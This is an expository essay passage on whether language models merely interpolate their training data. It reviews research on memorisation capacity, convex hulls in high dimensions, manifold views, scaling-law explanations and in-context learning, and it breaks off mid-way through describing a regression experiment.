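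*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with human reference answers on three creative tasks. In short stories by Pythia-12B, 77% of six-token strings were absent from the model's training text, compared with 78% in the human stories. The figures were 75% and 52% for lines of verse, and 87% and 91% for solutions to practical puzzles. Post-training a similar model, OLMo-7B, raised its share of new five-token strings on all three tasks, including from 41% to 71% on verse, even though the search for matches also covered the post-training text.

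A new string may be a bad one. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from stories by two OLMo models. The writers rejected about 91% of the quarter of expressions least like the training text as not creative, meaning unoriginal, senseless or out of place. In the models' stories, but not the human ones, expressions further from the training text were less likely to fit their context. This is some evidence for DeLong, because a function that relies on nearby examples should do worse when it has fewer of them. But the models were fairly small, and a system that had learned the rules of good prose imperfectly might show the same pattern.

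### How much a model can store

A model could hold its whole training text and still write new strings, so counting new strings doesn't measure how much it has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with text that a model can only memorise. They made strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 options, so that every token carries 11 bits and no string helps to predict another. After training a model on the strings, they calculated how many bits it would still take to write them down using the model's predictions, and counted the reduction as the amount the model had stored.

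As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised this only to about 3.8. Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a random-data test modelled on theirs.

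Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits. Its training text contains about 55 trillion bits, if each token carries 3.7, so the model could store about one part in 1,900 of it, even if it stored nothing else. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3, which saw fewer than two tokens per parameter, could store more than half of its training text. Both estimates extrapolate from capacity tests on models with at most 20 million parameters, so they are rough. But the argument that a model is too small to store its training text is much stronger for a small model trained on a very large corpus than it was for GPT-3.

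Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored less about particular passages and got better at predicting new ones. The researchers then gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages and checked whether they reproduced the rest. Models trained on a very small set always did, but those trained on the largest set reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The remaining exact reproductions were therefore of text that the models could predict without having trained on it.

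*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models memorised into three kinds. It counts a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, produces the next 32 exactly.

- Recitation is the reproduction of passages that occur at least six times in the corpus, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- Reconstruction is the completion of a simple pattern, for example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
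- Recollection covers everything else, which means passages that are rare and follow no such pattern.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the memorised text in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Small models were almost as good at reconstruction as large ones. An exact match is weak evidence of storage, since a model that had learned to count upwards could continue the number pattern correctly without having seen that text.

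### What follows from sparse coverage

A language model can't be a lookup table like the machine in Ned Block's thought experiment, which stores every possible conversation. The training corpus contains only a tiny fraction of those conversations, and the model's parameters couldn't store even the text the corpus contains. Something other than stored text must determine how the model responds to a new string.

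The 8-billion-parameter model has no room for most of its training text, so it has to compute continuations even for prompts that appear there. DeLong's claim that for such prompts "you simply return the continuation" therefore also needs to change. Morris and colleagues tested how well one can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. Their formula, which they checked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, implies that for an average passage this is no better than guessing once a model has been trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 per parameter. Such models seem to process old and new text in much the same way, except for passages repeated many times in training.

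None of this shows that they do it by averaging. Take a function that has to give 1 for the input 1, 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. All of these rules fit:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the input | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Copy the output of the nearest stored input | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Square the input, then add 5(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 46 |

Replacing the 5 in the last rule with any other number gives another rule that fits, so there are infinitely many. They give different outputs only for inputs outside the data, so we can't use the data to choose between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

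The same goes for language models on a much larger scale. Even if a model only had to name one next token for each twenty-token context, it could pick any of 50,000 tokens for each of the roughly 10⁹⁴ contexts missing from the corpus. Whether it learns to fill those gaps by averaging, by applying rules or in some other way depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to learn one function rather than another that fits the training data equally well. DeLong's argument needs evidence about that bias, which the string count doesn't provide.

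A program can also use stored text without measuring closeness in meaning. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one that finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in 5 trillion tokens and counts which tokens followed it there. It predicts the next token correctly 47% of the time. This works because coverage is sparse only for long strings. In the human text that Merrill and colleagues studied, 95% of the two-token strings were already in the Pile. A model could predict many tokens correctly by relying on short familiar pieces, and the count of twenty-token strings would be the same.

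### The comparison with human speakers

People also encounter mostly new sentences. In Merrill and colleagues' study, 98% of the ten-token strings that human writers produced were new, and their readers presumably understood them. Noam Chomsky called this ability the creative aspect of language use and made it a central problem for linguistics. Millière and Buckner give the classic explanation that speakers combine a finite stock of words according to a finite set of rules. We don't conclude that a person must be averaging over remembered sentences because they have encountered few of the possible ones. If that inference fails for people, it needs a further premise to work for language models.

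Chomsky and his followers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could infer that questions are formed by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Both rules fit these sentences, but the first would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?". According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, what children hear is compatible with many grammars and gives them no reliable reason to pick the right one. Yet they reliably learn it, without making the errors that rival grammars would produce, so Chomsky and his followers concluded that children must have inborn constraints specific to language.

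Millière and Buckner point out that language models see orders of magnitude more words than any child, and see them as text and code instead of hearing speech. This hardly changes coverage. If a child heard a hundred thousand times fewer words than Motif 3's corpus contains, the child's share of the plausible twenty-token strings would be one in 10¹⁴ instead of one in a billion, and both would still meet new strings nearly all the time. But the amount of data does affect how strong a bias the learner needs. A child who has heard few examples of a construction needs a strong bias towards the right rule, while a model with millions of examples could get most cases right with a much weaker one, perhaps by matching short familiar pieces. So a model's fluency isn't evidence that it learned language the way a child does. Millière and Buckner look for that evidence in small models trained on roughly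 what a child might hear, where researchers can remove a construction from the training text and test whether the model learns it anyway.

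## What "interpolation" means in high dimensions

Interpolation originally meant estimating a value between two known ones. If it was 10° at noon and 14° at two o'clock, a good guess for one o'clock is 12°. With a single variable, the meaning of "between" is clear. But an image or a passage of text takes thousands of numbers to describe, and people working with such data use "interpolation" in at least four ways.

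| Sense | What counts as interpolation |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | The input is a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights |
| Exact fitting | The model makes no errors on its training data |
| Learned surface | The input lies between training examples along a curved surface that contains the data |
| Training support | The input is sufficiently similar to training examples |

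The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. If the points are pins on a board, the hull is a rubber band stretched around them and everything inside it.

One input can count as interpolation in one sense and not in another. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the training set contains the points at 0° and 90°, with coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new input at 45° has coordinates (0.71, 0.71). The coordinates of any weighted average of the training points add up to 1, but those of the new point add up to 1.41, so it lies outside the hull. Along the circle, though, it is halfway between the training points. Adding more training points doesn't change this. Even with one at every whole degree, an input at 45.5° lies outside the hull by 0.00004. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the circle to show that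 every point in a random sample can lie outside the hull of the others.

### Exact fitting

Whether a model fits its training data exactly doesn't depend on what input it receives next. The rule in the earlier table matches every training example but gives 46 as the square of 4. Large language models don't fit their training text exactly, because different words often follow the same context and the models are too small to store the whole text. So DeLong presumably means something else by interpolation.

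Image classifiers often do fit their training data exactly, and they can still perform well on new data. As engineers add parameters, the error on new data typically falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. It can also appear in linear regression, which fits a single trend to all the data at once. Double descent therefore doesn't establish that networks rely on local interpolation between densely packed examples, although *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) takes it as a sign that they do.

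### Nearly everything lies outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new inputs to a modern network almost never fall inside the convex hull of its training data. They start from a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn independently and uniformly from a solid ball in d dimensions. When d is large and the number of points is below about 2^(d/2)/d, a new point drawn the same way almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the others.

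| Dimensions | Threshold for N |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹³ |
| 512 | 2 × 10⁷⁴ |
| 12,288, as in GPT-3's vectors | 10¹⁸⁴⁵ |

A short argument shows why the numbers are so large. If a new point x is a weighted average of the training points, then x·x is the same weighted average of the dot products of x with the training points. An average can't exceed its largest member, so some training point y must satisfy x·y ≥ x·x. For a given y, the points x that meet this condition fill a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to y. Its radius is at most half that of the large ball, so its volume is at most 1/2ᵈ as great. With N training points, the chance that x lies in the hull is therefore at most N/2ᵈ.

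In 100 dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of 10¹³ training points is below one in 10¹⁷, so passing the theorem's threshold is not enough to bring a new point inside. Balestriero and colleagues write that above the threshold a new point almost surely falls inside. The bound rules this out, but their argument needs only the other half of the theorem, that below the threshold a new point almost surely falls outside.

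Real images don't fill a ball evenly, but their structure need not bring new images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. They drew points from a bent line winding through d dimensions, where a single number locates any point. The sample needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. When they instead put the data in a flat four-dimensional space inside a larger one, the extra dimensions made no difference. The sample size needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be very large even for a curved line.

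Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images, including ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, turns each image into 512 numbers before classifying it. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. They did the same for an untrained copy of the network and for random weighted sums of the pixels.

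| Numbers used | Inside, trained network | Inside, untrained network | Inside, random sums of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| 20 | 26% | 30% | 48% |
| 30 | 1% | 3% | 22% |

A point inside the hull in all 512 coordinates would also be inside it in any 30 of them, so the share of new photographs inside in all 512 can hardly be above 1%. Training the network on these photographs did not bring new ones inside the hull. Such networks still classify new photographs well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will be right.

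*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies their claim to the models behind chatbots. For raw text, we can prove the claim without an experiment. We can write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, and join the lists to represent a string. A weighted average of different strings has fractions wherever they disagree, but a new string has only zeros and ones, so it is never an average of other strings. In this encoding, every prompt that doesn't repeat a training string lies outside the hull, so the claim that language models handle new prompts by interpolation is false.

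The claim is false for an uninteresting reason. By the same test, "Where is the nearest bank?" would count as extrapolation even for a model that had seen "Where's the nearest bank?" a thousand times.

### A smaller space inside the network

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but thinks Balestriero and colleagues applied it in the wrong space. A network may compute hundreds of numbers for each image while only a few of them vary independently, just as one angle fixes both coordinates of a point on a circle.

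He trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each classifier's last layer before the decision contained 128 numbers. He then trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress those 128 numbers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct the originals. He put the reconstructions back into the classifier. If the classifier was as accurate as before, the smaller set of numbers had kept the information the task required.

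In these small spaces, which needed only eight dimensions and sometimes four, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer dimensions. So by the hull definition, the networks were interpolating after all.

With 16 numbers per image, only about half the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance was a much better predictor of whether the classifier would be right. Images inside the hull were more likely to be misclassified the further they lay from the training images, and images outside the hull but close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly. The effect of hull membership varied between datasets and networks. The effect of distance was more consistent, although some distance measures failed for the weakest classifiers,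 which had a plain design and were trained on CIFAR-10.

Balestriero and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust hull counts made after compression. They used eight standard methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression kept the information needed for classification, but sorting images into ten categories may not require much information.

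His result about distance doesn't depend on the compression, because it also holds for the original 128 numbers. But those numbers come from near the end of the network's calculation, where a network that correctly classifies an image as a 7 will tend to place it near the training images of 7s. Nearness at that stage therefore predicts correct classification whether the network compares images with stored examples or has learned what makes a 7.

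*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a measure of similarity close to Domingos's kernel, computed from the network's gradients. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on printed ones, greater similarity to the training images was associated with higher accuracy. Some digits left out of training resembled familiar ones, as a 7 resembles a 1, but the network did not represent them as a distinct group. The study concludes that the network mostly memorises and interpolates. This is stronger evidence than a hull count, because similarity could have been unrelated to accuracy. However, it comes from a small image task, and the similarity measure is itself computed from the trained network.

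### Chollet's surface and his database of programs

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, uses "interpolation" to mean moving along a learned surface. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he notes that a 28-by-28 grid of grey pixels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, very few of which look like digits. Those few are connected, so one can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 through small changes, with every image along the way still looking like a digit. Averaging the pixels of the two images instead usually produces something that isn't a digit.

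Mathematicians call such a connected surface a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data, including language, lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space used to record them. Chollet compares training to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Two ink spots that almost touch in the ball can be far apart on the sheet. Once the network has flattened the sheet, interpolating between two points means moving along the paper.

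Chollet thinks this explains both why networks generalise and why they fail. In his view, they need training examples that densely cover the surface, and they can only generalise to inputs close to those examples, which he calls local generalisation. He thinks people can also use abstraction and reasoning to handle situations unlike any they have met. He is therefore claiming a limit on what networks can do, whereas DeLong's posts mainly describe what they are doing.

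Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) extends the idea to language models. It begins with word2vec, a system from 2013 that gave each word a list of numbers. Researchers found that taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave numbers close to those for "queen". The same change worked for many other pairs, so the system had learned an operation, "make this word female", that nobody had programmed.

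On Chollet's account, a large language model contains millions of such operations, and they can be far more complicated. He calls them vector programs because they take lists of numbers as input and return other lists. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite … in the style of" select a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The model is like a database that stores programs as well as facts. It is continuous, unlike an ordinary database, so there are usable entries between the ones that training put there. "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" selects a nearby program that gives slightly different results. Chollet presents this as one useful mental model among several.

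Experiments support the idea that language models are continuous better than the idea that they blend. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested six models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on inputs partway between the vectors for two words. If a model blended the two, the probability of a given answer would stay between its values for the two words. In about 20% of cases, the probability fell outside that range by more than 0.05, which the paper argues a simple interpolation account can't explain. These inputs don't correspond to any text, so the finding is about what kind of function the model is and is little evidence about ordinary use.

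Chollet's account also limits what DeLong's argument can show. A program for rewriting verse has to work on a poem it has never processed, and averaging the continuations of similar prompts wouldn't preserve that poem's content. If a model selects a program and applies it to new material, it does at least part of what DeLong contrasts with interpolation. Whether this amounts to reasoning depends on how general the programs are.

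Chollet thinks neural networks aren't very general. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it estimates answers by interpolating between sums in its training data. He argues that a network is a chain of smooth transformations, which is badly suited to step-by-step logic such as carrying a digit.

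A smooth function can compute a discrete rule exactly if its output is rounded. The carry from adding two digits is 0 if their total s is 9 or less and 1 if it is 10 or more. The smooth function 1/(1 + exp(−10(s − 9.5))) gives 0.007 at s = 9 and 0.993 at s = 10, so rounding its output always gives the right carry. A network that picks its most probable token does this kind of rounding at the end. Chollet's case therefore has to rest on his other claim, that training often fails to find such functions, and the only way to check that is to examine trained networks.

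### Leaving the surface altogether

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) adds a third way of going beyond the data, called hyperpolation. Suppose all the data lie along one straight line in a plane. Predicting the value at a new point on the line between two examples is interpolation, and predicting it at a point on the line beyond the last example is extrapolation. Predicting it at a point off the line is hyperpolation.

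His general definition uses a second kind of hull, the affine hull. This is the set of all weighted sums of the data points whose weights add up to one, where weights can now be negative. For two points it is the whole line through them, and for three points not on one line it is a whole plane.

- Interpolation is prediction inside the convex hull.
- Extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull.
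- Hyperpolation is prediction outside both.

It might seem impossible to say anything about a direction in which the data never vary. Ord's example shows that one sometimes can. Suppose scientists measure a quantity along a line and find that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)), which describes circular ripples like those from a stone dropped in a pond. The original curve is then a slice through the ripples 20 units from the centre. At the centre, this hypothesis predicts cos(0), or 1, whereas copying the nearest measurement gives cos(20), or about 0.41.

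Infinitely many surfaces besides the ripple contain the same slice. Ord thinks the ripple is the best guess because the whole is simpler than the part, and he doubts that one can do much better than copying when the whole isn't simpler. All of these surfaces fit the data equally well, so a learner needs an inductive bias towards simple wholes to pick the ripple.

*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a standard network that lacked such a bias. It was trained on binary examples whose last digit never changed in either the input or the output. The network learned nothing about that digit and failed on the test examples, which, in Ord's terms, lay off the flat space containing the training data. A network that applied the same rule to every digit would have succeeded. The paper argues more generally that models extrapolate more easily when they capture structure shared across the whole dataset.

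Ord extends the idea to curved surfaces. If all the data lie on the surface of a sphere, hyperpolation means moving to a larger or smaller sphere. He suggests that AI systems seemed to lack fundamental creativity because they have difficulty leaving the surface. His evidence was that, as of 2024, apparently none had produced a new result in mathematics or science.

Ord also discusses programs that turn a photograph into a short film. A photograph contains no variation in time, so predicting the next second from it is hyperpolation. But the program learned from many films, and a new photograph may be quite like the opening frames of some of them. Ord explains that such a program has learned to generalise from single pictures, presumably by interpolating and extrapolating over its training set. The same prediction is therefore hyperpolation from the photograph and may be interpolation over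 the films. Both descriptions could also apply to a language model that works out a new pattern from examples in its prompt.

### Fixing the measure in advance

In 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning only interpolates, whereas human-like thinking requires extrapolation. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that no method extrapolates, according to *Extrapolation in NLP*. On his view, a model that seems to extrapolate to a new kind of input is really interpolating, because it represents the new inputs in a way that makes them resemble the old ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most of what counts as extrapolation under the hull definition can also count as interpolation on a surface.

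Dietterich's reply preserves the claim that networks interpolate, but makes it much weaker. The string "4,817 + 2,266 =" may well be new to a model. But the sum can also be described column by column, giving the two digits and whether there is a carry from the right. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible columns, and any large body of arithmetic contains all of them many times, so every column of every sum is familiar. Under this description, a model or a child that carried out the schoolbook method without error would count as interpolating.

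This leaves the function view with a problem under either definition of interpolation. If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training text, language models don't do it. If it means moving along some surface, and we may choose the surface after seeing which answers were right, then any success counts as interpolation and no result could show otherwise. Interpolation would then be compatible with reasoning, contrary to DeLong's subtitle, "It's not reasoning, it's interpolation", because following a correct procedure would be a way of interpolating.

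The claim becomes testable when someone fixes the measure of similarity before looking at the answers. Millière and Buckner's definition allows this because it refers to regions that the training data support well, which can be regions of tasks as well as of inputs. They describe a sophisticated sceptic who says that language models mostly succeed in such regions and don't generalise reliably beyond them. Both parts of this view could turn out to be wrong once we know where the regions end.

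In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define extrapolation by the distance from a prompt to the nearest training sequence, under a measure chosen beforehand. Their example is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. They also propose inserting synonyms into the context before the model predicts, so that it predicts from a prompt similar to the original. In their tests this improved predictions for contexts outside the training data, which suggests that ordinary models don't make full use of similar contexts.

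The Hamming distance is precisely defined but a poor guide to meaning. "4,817 + 2,266 =" and "4,817 − 2,266 =" differ in one character but have very different answers, while two paraphrases may differ in almost every position. A researcher could get closer to meaning by using a separate network, frozen before the test, to measure distance. They could also count how often the relevant words or numbers occur in the training text.

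The averaging account can be tested with any of these measures. It predicts that accuracy will drop as inputs get further from the training examples, and that wrong answers will resemble the answers to nearby questions. Addition is a good test because averaging and column-by-column calculation should produce different mistakes. A model that averages over similar sums should do worse when the digits are rare in its training text, and Chollet says that language models without a calculator do this. If a model instead works column by column but sometimes loses a carry, it should do worse on sums with many carries, however common the digits are.

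## Why a function fitted to sparse data can still be right elsewhere

Averaging over nearby examples only works if new inputs have examples near them, and this takes more examples as the number of dimensions grows. If each input is a single number between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced examples put every new input within 0.05 of an example. With two numbers per input, the same spacing along each axis takes 100 examples, and with ten numbers it takes ten billion. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A corpus of 12.5 trillion examples could fill such a grid in at most thirteen dimensions.

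The error of a kernel smoother shows how severe the curse is. A wide kernel averages over examples unlike the new input, which biases the prediction. A narrow kernel averages over few examples, so the noise in them doesn't cancel out. Suppose there are n examples in d dimensions, the kernel has width h, and the function is smooth. The squared bias is then proportional to h⁴. The error from noise is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ), because the kernel covers roughly nhᵈ examples. The width that best balances the two gives the standard rate:

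mean squared error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d))

| Dimensions | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as many |
| 10 | 11 times as many |
| 100 | 67 million times as many |
| 12,288, as in GPT-3's vectors | 10⁹²⁵ times as many |

Language models plainly don't fail on new text, although this rate, taken alone, predicts that they should. The rate describes a smoother whose measure of similarity is fixed in advance, when all we know about the function is that it is smooth. A learner can do much better if the data vary in only a few ways, if the function is built from simple parts, or if the learner tends towards the right kind of rule.

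### Data that vary in few ways

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) applies the manifold hypothesis to this problem. If a network fits its function on a low-dimensional surface, the number that matters is that surface's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension.

Their theory starts by cutting a d-dimensional surface into N small cubes, where N is proportional to the number of parameters. Each cube has sides of length N^(−1/d). Inside each cube, the network approximates the true function by a flat piece. A smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the side:

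loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same exponent applies to a language model's reducible loss, the part of its loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) also derives this exponent for scaling with the amount of data. With D training examples, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and this distance corresponds to the side of the cube.

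Suppose the reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The implied dimension is then 4/0.095, or about 42, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.095), or about 1,500, times as much data. For model size, Sharma and Kaplan cite a measured exponent of 0.076 in language models, which implies about 53 dimensions.

To test the theory, they measured the dimension separately by comparing the distances from each internal vector to its two nearest neighbours. On a plane, the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first, but in 90 dimensions it is less than 1% further. They measured a dimension above 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters.

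| Exponent | Dimension, if exponent = 4/d | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 42 | 1,500 times |
| 0.076, the cited value for model size | 53 | 9,000 times |
| 0.044, the value for the measured dimension | 90 | 6 million times |

Sharma and Kaplan count this as agreement because their theory treats 4/d as a minimum that a function with special structure can exceed. Exceeding a minimum is a much weaker test than matching a predicted value. They did find a match when they trained small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the formula also fitted one set of photographs well. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the match for imitation but found the relationship "less clear" on standard image collections. The method for estimating d also tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true gap for GPT-2 may be larger.

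If the measured dimension is the relevant one, language models improve much faster with size than the theory predicts for a generic smooth function. The models may be using further structure in text, or the theory may be too simple for them, and Sharma and Kaplan leave both possibilities open. They measured a dimension of only about 7 for vectors from a single passage, so one number may not describe the surface.

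Low dimension is also only a partial explanation, because it makes new inputs more likely to have training examples nearby but gives no reason to expect correct answers far from all of them. The derivation assumes that the answer changes smoothly with the input, which it doesn't when a plus sign becomes a minus sign.

### Functions built from small parts

A function of many variables can be easy to learn if it is built from functions of a few variables each. Suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible values. A full table of its outputs needs 10⁸ entries. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two, it consists of seven functions of two inputs each. If the intermediate results also have ten possible values, seven tables of 100 entries are enough.

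With 16 inputs, the full table has 10¹⁶ entries, while the tables for the parts have only 1,500 in total. The curse of dimensionality now depends on the number of inputs to the largest part rather than to the whole function. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues developed this argument for deep networks, whose layers can compute such functions in stages.

In a simple test, Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of two random networks, one with three inputs and one with six, and trained new networks to imitate the sum. The measured dimension of the combined data was close to the two parts' dimensions added together. But the loss fell about as fast as it did for the harder part alone, which suggests that the trained networks had learned the two parts separately.

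Addition is an easy way to combine parts, though. Sharma and Kaplan note that it is less clear whether a network can find the parts when the loss doesn't split into a sum. In the eight-input example, the training data contain the inputs and the final output but none of the six intermediate results, so the learner has to discover them. Training may not find a small network that computes the function, even if one is proven to exist.

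### A bias towards simple rules

A learner can also escape the curse of dimensionality if its inductive bias favours the right rule. Micah Goldblum and colleagues have argued that neural networks are biased towards simple rules, as have Chris Mingard and colleagues. One proposed explanation is that more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one.

A single artificial neuron shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 if b + wx is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we pick b and w at random between −1 and 1 and compute its output for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Of the sixteen ways to assign 0 or 1 to four inputs, only two are constant, yet 58% of parameter settings produce one of those two. No setting produces the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1. A larger network can produce it, but with fewer parameter settings than produce a simple pattern. A search that starts from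 random parameters is therefore more likely to reach a simple function first.

A bias toward simple rules helps only if the truth is simple. A learner that has heard "walked", "jumped" and "played" will predict "goed" as the past tense of "go", because adding "-ed" is a simple rule that fits those examples, but the correct form is "went". If every possible rule were equally likely to be true, a preference for simple ones would do no better than guessing.

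Whether a function is simple also depends on the machine computing it. Column addition is simple from right to left, because each carry is ready when it is needed. A language model that writes the answer from left to right has to produce the leading digit first, although that digit may depend on a carry from the rightmost digits. The same sum can therefore be easier for a model that writes out intermediate steps first.

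### Smoother surfaces or more skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a steady fall in loss with size and data from the assumption that a model acquires knowledge in separate pieces. A piece might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. The same kind of curve is sometimes taken as evidence of the opposite, smooth interpolation.

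"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that models learn the most often needed skills first, and that how often text requires each skill follows a power law. Suppose the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k². A model with the first 10 skills lacks the skill it needs for about 6% of tokens, and a model with the first 100 lacks it for about 0.6%. Each tenfold increase in skills therefore cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size. If the frequencies fall more slowly from one skill to the next, the exponent is smaller, as it is for language models.

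Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task where this happens. It has 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string is odd. Overall similarity between strings hardly helps, because only three digits matter and changing any one of them reverses the answer. On each subtask, the networks abruptly went from failing to succeeding as they got larger or had more data, but the average over all subtasks still followed a smooth power law.

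The results for real language models were less clear. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, while on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain the more gradual improvement by saying that those predictions draw on several skills. That may be right, but smooth interpolation would also produce gradual improvement.

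A lookup table would also produce a power law as it grew to cover rarer questions, if the frequencies of the questions followed one. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a similar result by Marcus Hutter for learning a set of discrete features. So a smooth curve does not show whether a model has gained a finer approximation, new procedures or more stored facts.

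The two accounts do differ over how the exponents relate:

| Account | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth interpolation | 4/d | 4/d |
| Discrete skills | α | α/(α + 1) |

In the skills account, the exponent for data is smaller than the one for model size because a model has to see enough examples of a skill to learn it, and rare skills require disproportionately more text. If the exponent for model size is 0.076, the one for data should be 0.071. Sharma and Kaplan report that measured exponents for data are nearly always slightly larger than those for model size, so neither prediction is exactly right, and the skills account gets the direction of the difference wrong.

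*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the account predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a variant in which the two exponents are equal, but doesn't claim that this variant fully describes scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits into one formula, in which a larger model gains less when there is too little new text for it to learn more skills. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three explanations of scaling and says that the causes of scaling "remain poorly understood".

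### An experiment on stored and unseen tasks

Knowing exactly what averaging over the training examples would predict helps us tell whether a network has learned a general method. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment where that prediction can be known exactly. The experiment tests in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

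Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer on a fixed set of tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to sixteen examples from one task, each made of eight random numbers and a target. The target was the weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The transformer had to predict each target from its eight numbers and the examples before it. The tasks were reused throughout training, with new random examples every time. The researchers then tested the transformer on tasks with weights not used in training.

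They compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first, the memoriser, stores the weights of every training task and averages them, counting a task more if it fits the examples in the prompt better. This is kernel smoothing over training tasks, and it has the smallest possible average error on prompts from those tasks. The second, ridge regression, calculates the weights from the prompt alone, pulling them slightly towards zero.

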